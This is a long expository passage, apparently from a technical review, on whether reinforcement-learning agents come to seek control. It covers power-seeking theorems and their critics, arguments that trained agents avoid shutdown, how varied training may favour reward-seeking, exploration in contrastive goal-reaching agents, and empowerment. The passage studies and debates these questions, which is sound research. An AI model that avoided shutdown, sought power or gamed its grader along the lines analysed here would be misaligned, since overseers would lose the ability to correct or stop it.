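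Designers can also put other goals into the reward directly. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards an agent for its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to do a set of other tasks. In small grid worlds, this made agents less likely to make irreversible changes, even when the other tasks were randomly generated. Turner designed it to limit side effects rather than to give the agent more control.

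### What is true of most goals

A separate argument for expecting agents to seek control is based on counting goals. Turner and four co-authors published it in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which later became a chapter of Turner's thesis. Its theorems concern how often each action is best when a reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way.

Suppose an agent stands before two one-way doors. The left door leads to a closet, and the right door leads to a passage with two closets, where the agent must choose one. The agent is patient, so it cares almost entirely about where it ends up. If the rewards are shuffled randomly among the closets, each closet is equally likely to have the highest one, so going right is best two times out of three. Turner proves that in many environments, most reward functions favor keeping options open in this way.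 They also favor avoiding shutdown, since shutdown is a state with no exits.

But each shuffled reward function describes an agent with one fixed goal. If the best closet is behind the left door, the agent goes left and gives up the other two. The theorem is about the proportion of these agents that would go right, and none of them needs to value options for their own sake.

Thorstad, a philosopher, makes a related point about the word "most". An agent that is unsure of its rewards already accounts for that uncertainty when it chooses, so what it would have done under shuffled rewards doesn't affect its behavior. Counting possible rewards matters only to an outside observer who thinks the designers or the environment could easily have given the agent different ones. Thorstad argues that this view underestimates the designers' judgment in choosing rewards.

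Training on many goals makes the assumption more plausible in one respect. In Veeriah and colleagues' two-room world, the program drew goals from a long list, sometimes at random, so an average over goals describes the agent's training rather than an observer's ignorance of its goal. But the agent always received its current goal as an input, so the average had no direct effect on its choices.

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

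Much of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems show at most a tendency to preserve options, which is far weaker. His argument doesn't address the narrower question of whether many goals favour a preference for control, because that preference, as meant here, is close to a tendency to preserve options. His point about degree still applies, since an agent might value its options and yet give them up for little in return.

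He uses his *Dreamland* example to challenge the counting itself. He adds a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose a patient agent must choose between Dreamland, with ten such states, and a room with two places to stay. If every state is equally likely to have the highest reward, Dreamland is best in ten cases out of twelve. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there and stay.

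One response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them alike. But then counting states is little help in predicting what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown. The other response is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to get dangerous agents to retire.

The same problem affects average goal value. A sealed room with a dial that can point in a thousand directions offers a thousand goals if each exact state is a separate goal, but only one if just the agent's location counts. An agent could therefore prefer "control" and favor the sealed room over an ordinary house. Proponents can reply that practical training often uses coarser goals, such as Craftax's "stand next to a cow", but someone still has to choose them.

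### Goals that training leaves open

Turner's theorems concern the best policies for given rewards, not trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the results to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, meaning some internal representation of which outcomes it favors, and that this goal may differ from the reward the designers used.

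Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all reward functions that fit the agent's behavior in training the *training-compatible goal set*.

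They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. For example, it might be in an unfamiliar building with an off switch and three rooms where it could stay for good. With a discount of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. Shutting down gives its reward only once, so it can be best only if that reward is very high, such as 50 when the rooms give 1, 2 and 3.

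Swapping the 50 with the reward of any room makes staying in that room worth 500 and shutting down worth 3 at most, so the agent should stay on. The swap doesn't change the agent's behavior in training, because the agent never saw any of these states then. Each of the three possible swaps leads to a different goal, so for every compatible goal that favors shutdown, at least three favor staying on.

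If the agent could keep returning to n states, at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. For 3 rooms that is 75 percent, and for 99 rooms it is 99 percent. On the map, suppose the whole place were new to the agent and entering C ended the run. The agent could keep returning to H, A and B, so at least three quarters of the compatible goals would lead it to avoid C.

To get from goals to behavior, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also assume the number of states is finite, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

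The last assumption limits what the result implies for hindsight-trained agents. The theorem covers unfamiliar regions, and an agent that has practiced throughout its world has none there. The theorem also concerns an agent with a single learned goal, while a goal-conditioned policy gets a new goal with each command. It applies best to an agent that has moved somewhere new and acquired a goal of its own that isn't in the command.

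Critics mainly object that trained networks don't learn goals by random choice, so the percentage of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a real agent will avoid it. In CoinRun, for example, a compatible reward function can give any reward to positions that never came up in training, so a randomly chosen one would often send the agent somewhere arbitrary. The actual agent ran to the end of the level, as it had throughout training. Assuming that the agent would keep doing what used to go with reward would have predicted this much better than choosing a compatible goal at random.

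One reply is that the theorem is only meant to predict whether the agent avoids shutdown, not where it goes. An agent trying to reach the end of the level also does better if nobody switches it off on the way. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what this particular goal requires, and the n ÷ (n + 1) figure gives it no further support.

Another dispute is about whether agents have goals of this kind. As Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge, Turner has argued that a trained agent may not learn to optimize its reward. Defenders answer that the network doesn't need to contain anything like a reward function, as long as its behavior is optimal for one. But almost any behavior fits some reward function after the fact. If critics are right that the set of possible goals is too broad to predict what an agent will do, allowing looser kinds of goals won't help.

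### From useful to valued

The theorems treat control as a means. The stronger form of the view is that agents learn to value control for its own sake. Some intermediate steps help with many different tasks, so training reinforces them repeatedly, while it reinforces any particular destination only when that destination is the goal. An agent could therefore develop a lasting preference for those steps.

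Turner describes a future in which developers train agents on a broad range of tasks. The agents' learned objectives come to prioritize "staying alive, gaining resources, and forming coalitions" because these had improved their performance in training. Turner offers this as an illustration and calls it "implausibly specific". Richard Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar argument about useful means becoming goals.

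The map shows how a preference for control might begin. At A, three of the four goals (H, B and C) require a step to H, and only goal A requires staying. An agent that had to act before reading its goal should step to H. If the network quickly learns this as a general habit and learns the exception only later, the habit may persist. Something similar may explain why a few Craftax goals became easier when agents had more goals to practice.

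But training also corrects habits that reduce reward. An agent that steps to H when it should stay at A loses a little reward, and one that refuses to enter C when C is its goal loses 0.9 each time. The second mistake should disappear quickly if C is often the goal. A preference that loses little reward could survive, such as a habit of breaking ties in favor of H, taking a slightly longer route, or a tendency that appears only when the goal is unfamiliar. Success rates would rarely reveal any of these. The experiment with the microwave and the mug also suggests that habits needn't spread from one command to another.

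The habit would be more likely to develop in runs with changing goals, because staying out of C is then often right even when C is the goal. Such runs could also show whether an agent values open options as a means or as an end. Researchers could train an agent on runs of three goals and always tell it how many were left. By the earlier calculation, it should refuse to enter C at the start and agree once at most one goal remains after the current one. If it still refused on its last goal after plenty of practice, it would be giving up 0.9 for options it could never use, and would seem to value them for their own sake.

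### What varied training selects for

The argument from learning assumes that training strengthens whatever tends to accompany reward. Selection models make this precise. Suppose half of an agent's attempts pass through H and earn 0.8 on average, while the other half avoid H and earn 0.4, so the overall average is 0.6. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share passing through H rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 67 percent. This is a simple case of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Because the calculation uses only the correlation with reward, passing through H would become more common even if H contributed nothing and the easy goals happened to lie beyond it.

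*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model learning to solve math word problems with GRPO, the group-comparison method that Xu and colleagues adapted for robots. The traits were 15 *features*, patterns in the model's internal activity that a second network had learned to identify. Over 20 updates, features tended to increase if they initially correlated positively with reward and decrease if they correlated negatively, although the size and course of the changes varied. The equation's predictions closely matched the measured totals. This supports the general mechanism, but the traits were unrelated to control, and all the problems were of one kind.

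*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, considers what happens to *reward-seeking* when there are many kinds of tasks. A reward-seeking model reasons about how its work will be graded and then acts to get a high grade. The alternative is a set of local skills that earn reward on particular tasks and involve no reasoning about grading.

In the model, the agent's skill at each approach improves with use, and progress on one task carries over to similar tasks. With a single task, the agent may become good enough at the task-specific approach before reward-seeking spreads. With many tasks, every improvement in reward-seeking on one task also helps on the others, so it can spread even if it was rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be. The boundary between these outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop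 in the starting probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

The result depends on reward-seeking giving an average advantage in skill and transferring between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it, and that every attempt clearly either involves thinking about reward or doesn't. It describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. One commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the extra thinking that reward-seeking requires. An agent that still needs the local skill may gain little by also thinking about the grader.

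Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

Both models concern reward-seeking, and neither shows that varied training produces a preference for control. *Physics of RL* mentions in a footnote that much of its discussion could also apply to seeking power as a means. This is plausible, because staying in well-connected places also works in many environments.

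The analogy is weakest in how much each behaviour helps the agent. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task. Staying near H helps only if the agent might need to go somewhere else, and in an episode with one known goal, it is never better than going straight to that goal. It may still help an agent that hasn't learned the routes, since mistakes made near H are easier to undo than a step into C, but this advantage shrinks as the agent improves.

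The goal input also makes it easy for a network to distinguish its tasks. When two tasks call for opposite behavior, such as entering C and staying out of it, the network can learn to switch between the two behaviors instead of learning a compromise. A general strategy is more likely to develop when tasks are hard to distinguish or when the same behavior suits them all. Adding a thousand more fixed goals does little to create those conditions. Hiding the goal for part of each run or changing it midway does more, because the agent then has to act without full information about what it will need to reach.

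## Why agents explore when nothing rewards exploration

An agent with one fixed goal can also lack information, because at first it doesn't know how to reach that goal. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave agents a single distant goal, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to start with. The agents learned to push, grasp and lift objects before they had ever reached the goal. If goal-reaching is only a skill used on command, it isn't obvious why agents would learn these things before they could do what they were commanded to do.

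### One distant goal

The method is the contrastive learning described earlier, except that the agent always pursues the same hard goal while it gathers experience, such as a block lying in the far bin. Researchers usually have the agent pursue a mix of easy and hard goals at this stage. The policy still trains on many relabeled goals from the agent's own attempts.

Liu and colleagues expected this to work badly. Until the agent reaches the goal, its value estimates for that goal have no basis, and the method has no explicit mechanism for exploration.

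Three of their four tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of them:

| Task | Random actions | Single-goal agent's first success (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 successes in 600,000 attempts | attempt 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 | attempt 9,329 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 | attempt 11,724 |
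| Put a peg in a hole | 0 in 600,000 | attempt 15,895 |

The robot first learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. Some of its early behavior looked like play, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over and knocking the peg against the box. As it began to reach the goal reliably, it moved the object to new positions less often. Every run eventually solved the robot tasks, but in different ways. In the bin task, one run pushed the block against the wall and flicked it over, while another lifted it and dropped it gently.

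On all four tasks, this agent did considerably better than one that gathered experience with human-chosen goals ranging from easy to hard. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, rarely reached the goal, even with hindsight relabeling or a reward for partial progress. A method that generates its own halfway goals had some success, but only in the spiral maze.

Liu and colleagues could not explain the exploration, but they found two clues. When they trained the policy on the single goal alone, it did worse, so practice on other goals was helping. The design of the critic also mattered. Their critic takes the dot product of two embeddings, one for the state and action and one for the goal. When they replaced it with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together as input, the single-goal agent went from doing better than the agent with mixed goals to doing worse.

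Similar exploration appears when several agents have to cooperate. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams trained to reach a goal tried out ways of coordinating in tasks where other methods never succeeded.

### A reward that nobody wrote

Bastankhah and colleagues trace the exploration to the embeddings. They define the *goal similarity* of a state as the dot product of its embedding and the goal's. They scale every embedding to length 1, so goal similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

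Their first theorem shows that the policy acts as if each state gave a reward equal to its goal similarity. The theorem assumes that the embedding of a state and action equals the average embedding of the states that follow, with sooner states counting for more. The critic's score for an action is then the average goal similarity of the states that follow it, weighted the same way.

Suppose one action takes the agent through a corridor with a goal similarity of 0.2 and, a step later, into a room with a similarity of 0.8, where it stays. With a discount of 0.9, the corridor has a weight of 0.1 and the room 0.9, so the action scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Another action leads straight to a room with a similarity of 0.3 and scores 0.3. The agent heads for the first room, whether or not the goal is there.

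The assumption is an idealization, and Bastankhah and colleagues justify it in two simplified cases. In one, the recorded attempts share no states. In the other, the embeddings are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The average embedding is then much shorter than the theorem requires but points in the right direction, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

### Why visited places lose their appeal

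Before training, all embeddings are nearly alike, so every state looks like the goal. The second theorem describes what happens to states the agent visits without finding the goal.

The analysis assumes that the goal's embedding stays fixed, that the goal is not among the visited states, and that every other embedding starts with the same component pointing toward the goal, plus independent random noise. If the embeddings have many dimensions, the program compares many examples at once, and each update is small, then training almost certainly shrinks that component to zero, leaving the visited states with a goal similarity of 0.

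The critic has to distinguish real future states from random ones, and a component shared by all embeddings doesn't help. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and the shared component has length 0.8. If the rest of their embeddings are perpendicular, two unrelated states have a dot product of 0.8² = 0.64. A perfectly matched pair has a dot product of 1, so the gap is only 0.36. Without the shared component, the gap would be 1.

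The updates shrink the shared component indirectly. They lengthen the parts that differ, and rescaling the embedding to length 1 then shrinks every part. For example, an embedding with 0.8 toward the goal and 0.6 in other directions has length 1. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the length becomes about 1.06, and rescaling reduces the 0.8 to about 0.75.

Once the agent finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states that led to it. Training then pulls those states' embeddings toward the goal's, which creates a path of states with high similarity to the goal that the agent can follow next time. Bastankhah and colleagues have not proved that this path always forms, but it did in their experiments.

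The proof doesn't strictly cover the original robots, because it depends on rescaling the embeddings and Liu and colleagues did not rescale theirs. There is some evidence that the account still applies. In the task with the block and two bins, the robot's hand moved toward regions of high goal similarity, the similarity there then fell, and the hand moved on.

The process resembles R-MAX, a much older exploration algorithm that treats every untried option as if it gives the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise. This optimism is built into R-MAX by design, but here it comes from the initial embeddings.

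### Mazes, towers and an imaginary goal

Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether neural networks cause the exploration by building a version of the agent without a network. This version stores 16 numbers for each state in a table and is given the outcome of every action. It tends to choose the action whose next state has the highest goal similarity.

One experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. At first, the most visited arrangements had high goal similarity. As the search went on, they had the lowest, and after the agent solved the puzzle, they had the highest again. This happened with three, four and five disks.

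The researchers then replaced the 16 numbers with a separate similarity score for every pair of states. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. The researchers conclude that the exploration comes from learning compact embeddings rather than from neural networks. The comparison shows that states need to share a set of numbers, but it is weaker evidence about how compact those embeddings have to be.

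The agent's network still affects how well it performs. Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth of contrastive agents' networks from the usual handful of layers to as many as 1,024. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper agents learned different kinds of behavior from the shallow ones.

Bastankhah and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test proposed earlier, in which an agent gets an impossible goal. They gave the table-based agent a random embedding as its goal, one that matched no state in a four-room maze. The agent explored the whole maze, starting with the room it was in, and each room's similarity to the goal fell after the agent visited it. In the end, every state's similarity was about 0 and the agent wandered at random.

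That is what the skill view predicts when all the estimates are equal. A preference for control would have kept the agent near well-connected places after the search failed. But the maze had no traps, and a random walk often passes through well-connected places anyway, so a weak preference could have gone unnoticed.

Liu and colleagues, however, found that a neural-network agent explored little of a maze when given an impossible goal. The agent seemed to head for the goal and got stuck. This is probably because a network can estimate which places are close to an unreachable spot, whereas a random embedding contains no information about closeness.

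### What happens with many goals

The results here run against the idea that training on more goals gives an agent a stronger drive to explore. Bastankhah and colleagues compared the single-goal agent with one that pursued a new random goal embedding in every attempt. Both agents started with two small patches of the maze that did not resemble the imaginary goal.

The single-goal agent avoided the patches and kept moving to places it hadn't ruled out. The other agent visited the patches because some of its random goals led there, which added them to its training data. The older rooms then no longer had to become less similar to the imaginary goal to be distinguishable, and their similarity to it never fell to 0. This second agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity stayed slightly higher than elsewhere.

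This form of exploration depends on collecting experience with one goal, and it doesn't increase as the agent practices more commands. Training the policy on many relabeled goals still helped Liu and colleagues' robots.

An agent can pursue several goals at once, but the researchers had to set this up by adding the embeddings of two goals, rescaling the result and using it as the commanded goal. The agent reached the two goals about equally often and frequently visited both in one attempt. When the researchers commanded only one goal, the agent took a route that didn't pass the other.

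### False goals and forbidden rooms

If goal similarity steers the agent, changing it should change where the agent goes. In one test, Bastankhah and colleagues paused training at several points and moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal. The agent went to the nearest region with high goal similarity, even when a shorter path led to the goal.

They also planted a false goal by fixing the embeddings of a patch in the maze's top-right room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room far more than it otherwise would have. Even in attempts where it reached the real goal, it often detoured to the patch on the way.

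The detours are the best evidence here for the opposing view. The agent delayed reaching its commanded goal to visit a place its designers had never rewarded. But the researchers had frozen the patch's embeddings, so training could not correct them. In an ordinary run, visits to a patch without the goal would have lowered the patch's similarity to the goal. The patch also attracted the agent because it resembled the goal, not because the agent could reach much from it.

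The same method can keep an agent away from a place. The researchers set the embeddings of a whole room to the opposite of the goal's, so that its goal similarity was −1. The agent avoided the room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. They describe this as a preliminary form of safety-aware exploration. It lets a designer mark a region as off limits without writing a penalty. However, the agent avoids the room only because its embeddings are unlike the goal's, so the designer would have to redo the marking for each new goal.

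### Search or curiosity

An agent that explores because it seeks novelty should go wherever there is something new. Researchers often test this with a "noisy TV", a source of endless random change that an agent can observe but not influence. Bastankhah and colleagues added one to the four-room maze as a number that changed randomly whenever the agent was in the bottom-left room. In a separate test, they gave the agent a third dimension to move in, which it fully controlled but didn't need.

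The table compares the single-goal agent with an agent that got a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for novelty. It shows how many grid cells each agent had visited in each maze after 300,000 steps.

| Maze | Cells | Single goal | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| With random noise in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| With an unneeded third dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

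The agent with the novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, and kept going back after it had found the goal. The single-goal agent mostly ignored the noise, so its exploration doesn't come from a general preference for new states.

The result for the third dimension is less clear. The agent visited about 530 of the 1,331 cells (40%), but only 121 cells lie on the level that contains the start and the goal, so it visited at least 400 cells it didn't need to. The agent may have been searching the extra levels because it didn't know in advance that they were irrelevant, or it may have had a mild interest in whatever it can control. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

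### Longer searches

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) builds on the same geometry. Its agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes in simulation, without rewards or demonstrations. Agents with novelty or curiosity bonuses had not succeeded once in a billion steps.

The method treats embeddings of length 1 as points on a sphere and places intermediate targets, or waypoints, along the arc from the current state to the goal. It estimates how many waypoints the trip needs, then has the agent pursue the farthest one that seems within reach. Park and colleagues base this estimate partly on a result from Bastankhah and colleagues for evenly spread embeddings, which Park's group extends to several consecutive jumps. With each jump, the average embedding gets shorter but still points in a predictable direction.

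In two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, the goal stayed at the most distant spot throughout training. The new method did better than every alternative. Ordinary contrastive learning had some success, but most of the other methods had none. On the eight-cube tower, versions with no waypoints or a fixed number of them made little progress. Following goal similarity is evidently enough to get an agent exploring, but very long tasks also need a planner.

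Goal similarity measured by a plain dot product is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a trip that is easy one way and impossible the other. Park and colleagues add a learned rotation to capture this difference. When they removed it, their agent failed to learn the tasks they tested. On the map with the hub, the similarity between H and C is the same whichever one is the goal, so similarity alone isn't enough to identify C as a trap.

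### Two readings of the same behavior

On the skill view, all of this is a search for the commanded goal. The agent goes where the goal might be, rules places out, and stops searching once it finds the goal. If it searches everywhere without finding it, it has no further direction. The detours to the false patch also fit this view, because the researchers had in effect given the agent wrong information about where its goal was.

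Exploration can also serve a goal in other kinds of training. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* describes agents that train across many environments and get no bonus for exploring. They can still learn to explore if the environments have recurring structure, the agents have memory, and training can credit an early action for a much later reward. Information is then instrumentally valuable because it helps the agents get more reward later.

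Supporters of the opposing view can point out that the internal reward came out of training without anyone writing it. It steered the agent's behavior, at times away from a goal the agent could have reached directly. If training can produce one such reward, it might produce others, including one for well-connected places. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an agent can only have the motives its designers specify.

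But this reward often leads the agent away from control. Suppose an agent on the map is looking for a goal it hasn't found. It passes through H constantly, so H's goal similarity has dropped to 0.1, while B and C are still at 0.8. If the agent enters C, it stays there, and the average goal similarity of the states that follow is 0.8. If it enters B and then moves back and forth between B and H, the average is about 0.47. By the formula in the first theorem, the agent therefore prefers C, a dead end that an agent with a preference for control would leave until last.

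## Does knowing what is reachable make an agent seek it?

A searching agent can walk into C because its estimates don't account for what it could still do from there. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent could influence what happens next. Researchers have built agents that earn reward for increasing empowerment, and others that only learn a range of skills. Comparing the two helps distinguish between knowing what is reachable and seeking the states from which the most is reachable.

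### Counting what an agent could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted one rule that could guide any animal or robot, so that nobody would have to write a new objective for each. They proposed that an agent should keep its options open when everything else is equal. People seek money, chimpanzees seek status, and good players of the board game Othello prefer positions with many legal moves, and in each case success brings more options.

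The definition comes from the theory of communication. It treats the agent's next few actions as a message and what the agent senses afterwards as the message that arrives:

empowerment = the largest possible I(actions; later sensor reading)

The *mutual information* I measures how much the result reveals about which actions the agent took. Suppose an agent presses one of eight buttons at random. If each button lights a different lamp, the lamp shows which button was pressed, so the mutual information is 3 bits because 2³ = 8. If every button lights the same lamp, the mutual information is 0 bits, however many buttons there are. "The largest possible" means that the agent may choose some actions more often than others if this increases the mutual information.

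When every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move in four directions reaches 5 squares in one step and 13 in two, which gives 2.3 and 3.7 bits. On the map with the hub, if the agent may also stay where it is, the values are:

| Place | Reachable in one step | Reachable in two steps |
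|---|---|---|
| H | 4 places, 2 bits | 4 places, 2 bits |
| A or B | 2 places, 1 bit | 4 places, 2 bits |
| C | 1 place, 0 bits | 1 place, 0 bits |

With a two-step lookahead, H no longer has any advantage over A and B, and only the trap differs from the others. Average goal value followed much the same pattern for a patient agent.

The two measures differ more when outcomes are random. Where the agent lands from the launch pad doesn't depend on what it chose, so the pad's empowerment is 0 bits, while the hall with its ten rooms has 3.3 bits. Empowerment therefore measures control, not luck, though an agent that must estimate it from experience can still get it wrong.

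Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. Far from any obstacle, an agent on the grid can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now end on the same square with the box in different places. When they removed the box's position from the agent's sensor, empowerment fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. The companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, compares this to a person who can make a neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the firing, but the person will never know about this control without perceiving some effect.

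Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, open with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that seeking empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that needs no task and helps with a range of goals. They don't regard the evidence as conclusive, and they make a clear exception for goals in places with low empowerment. An agent that maximizes empowerment won't go to such places, so on the map it would never enter C.

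Salge and colleagues also distinguish empowerment from curiosity. An agent driven by empowerment has no reason to explore if it already has a lot of influence where it is, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

### Exerting control and being in control

Ji and colleagues use a separate measure for each of their hiker's two options, walking down a trail and staying at the peak. In their formulas, Z is a *skill*, an input that selects one way of acting, much as a commanded goal does. S₊ is the agent's state at a random later moment. If the discount is 0.9, that moment is chosen by counting forward from the present with a 10 percent chance of stopping at each step.

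effective empowerment of policy π at s = I(Z; S₊), starting from s

potential empowerment of s = the highest effective empowerment any policy could have at s

Suppose eight trails lead from the peak to eight villages. If we ignore the chance of stopping on the way, a hiker who picks a trail at random and follows it exerts 3 bits of control, because anyone who later sees the hiker in a village can tell which trail they took. But the hiker then has fewer options, because the slope is much harder to climb than to descend. A hiker who stays at the peak exerts no control but keeps all 3 bits of potential empowerment.

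A third formula describes an agent that heads for the peak and stays there. Its policy maximizes potential empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted:

the expected sum of 0.9^t × (potential empowerment of the state at step t)

The first two formulas don't make an agent do this. Calculating a state's potential empowerment requires finding the policy that would exert the most control from there, but no agent has to follow that policy. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the influence of people working alongside robots, calls the maximizing policy "a device for scoring the state".

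A goal-conditioned policy fits the first formula if the commanded goal is treated as the skill. A competent agent that starts at H and is equally likely to be sent to any of the four places exerts 2 bits of control, even though a quarter of the commands send it to C, where its potential empowerment is 0.

### What makes a state central

Earlier researchers had noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central ones. In the 2005 maze, squares with high empowerment were usually a short distance from all the others. But "central" is hard to define when outcomes are random or positions vary continuously. Ji and colleagues give a definition that works in those cases.

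From any starting state, each way of acting produces a certain mix of future states, such as 80 percent kitchen and 20 percent hall. Take all the mixes the agent could produce, and find the one mix that is as close as possible to the most distant of them. This is like finding the center of the smallest circle that encloses a group of towns. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of the circle:

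potential empowerment of s = the minimum over q of [the maximum over p of KL(p ‖ q)]

Here p is any mix the agent can produce and q is the center. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a kind of distance between mixes. It measures how much information someone loses by expecting q when the actual mix is p.

From H, the agent can reach any of the four places with certainty. The center is a mix that gives each place a probability of one quarter, and its distance to each certain outcome is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. From C, the agent can produce only one mix, so the circle has radius 0. The best skills always lie on the edge of the circle, which makes them as easy as possible to tell apart.

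How central a state is in this sense can depend on more than the agent's location. In one experiment, an agent started at the bottom of a corridor in a small grid. It could enter the areas on either side only if it held a key, which lay at the top. With potential empowerment as its reward, the agent fetched the key and then returned to the middle. The middle square was a more central state with the key than without it.

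Doorways can also be central. In a larger grid divided by a wall with one gap, empowerment was highest in the gap when the agent looked far ahead. With a discount of 0.5, which makes the agent shortsighted, the middle of each half also scored highly. The paper also shows that potential empowerment measures how much time an agent saves by committing to a skill, which helps explain the gap's high score. At H, an agent that picks one of the four destinations at random on each attempt needs four attempts on average to end up at A. If it commits to the skill for A, it needs one. The saving is log₂(4 ÷ 1), or 2 bits again. Commitment matters a great deal in a doorway because left and right lead to different halves of the grid.

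### When empowerment helps with a new task

The corkscrew argument assumes that having options pays off later. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that has already learned a set of skills and then receives a reward it has never seen. The agent picks whichever skill earns the most. If J is what it earns on average over many possible rewards, then:

J ≥ I(Z; S₊) ÷ 2.0

Information is measured in nats, so 1 bit is about 0.69. The theorem requires a finite number of states, with each state's reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states. An agent that couldn't choose between skills would earn 0 on average, so J is the expected gain from being able to choose.

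If an agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty, the theorem guarantees a value of at least 0.34, while the true value is 0.80. This minimum gets closer to the true value as skills become more reliable, and further from it as the number of skills grows. The theorem only partly confirms the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues, because it sets a minimum and a state with more empowerment can still be a worse place to wait for a task.

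In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can go from one spot to either of two rooms with certainty. From another spot, it can aim for any of three rooms, but 20 percent of the time it lands in one of the other two. The first spot has 1 bit of empowerment and the second about 0.66. If each room's reward comes from the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best available skill earns an average of 0.56 from the first spot and 0.59 from the second. The third room raises the average reward slightly more than the unreliability lowers it, even though it adds less information than the unreliability removes.

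Two further counterexamples are more serious, and the first involves continuous states. Suppose a robot can place its fingertip on any of a million points inside a circle one millimeter across. It has about 20 bits of empowerment, far more than the hiker with eight villages. But if reward changes by at most 1 per meter, the rewards at any two of those points differ by at most 0.001, so the choice of point hardly matters. With infinitely many points in the circle, empowerment has no upper limit, but the benefit is still at most 0.001. The sealed room with a dial raised the same problem for average goal value.

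Engineers can limit this by setting how large a difference must be to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state matter and adds noise to the reading. Differences much smaller than the noise then contribute almost nothing, and the total stays finite.

In the other counterexample, rewards vary unevenly, which breaks the theorem's assumption that every state is equally likely to matter. Suppose an agent can go to any of 1,024 rooms, but every future task gives the same reward in all of them. The agent has 10 bits of empowerment but gains nothing from being able to choose a room. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any amount of empowerment if the rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills don't affect.

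These results also bear on the view that practice on many goals favors a preference for control. That view is right only if control helps across the goals in training. Control does help when the goals are distinct places that matter about equally, as in the two-room world, but it may not when the tasks depend on a few things and the agent mostly influences other things.

### One policy for skills, another for control

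*Scaling Empowered Agents* puts the two kinds of empowerment into two separate policies. Every attempt has two phases:

1. The *potential policy* acts for 100 steps and takes the agent wherever it likes.
2. The program draws a skill at random, and the *skill policy* carries it out from there for the next 300 steps, or up to 900 in the largest world.

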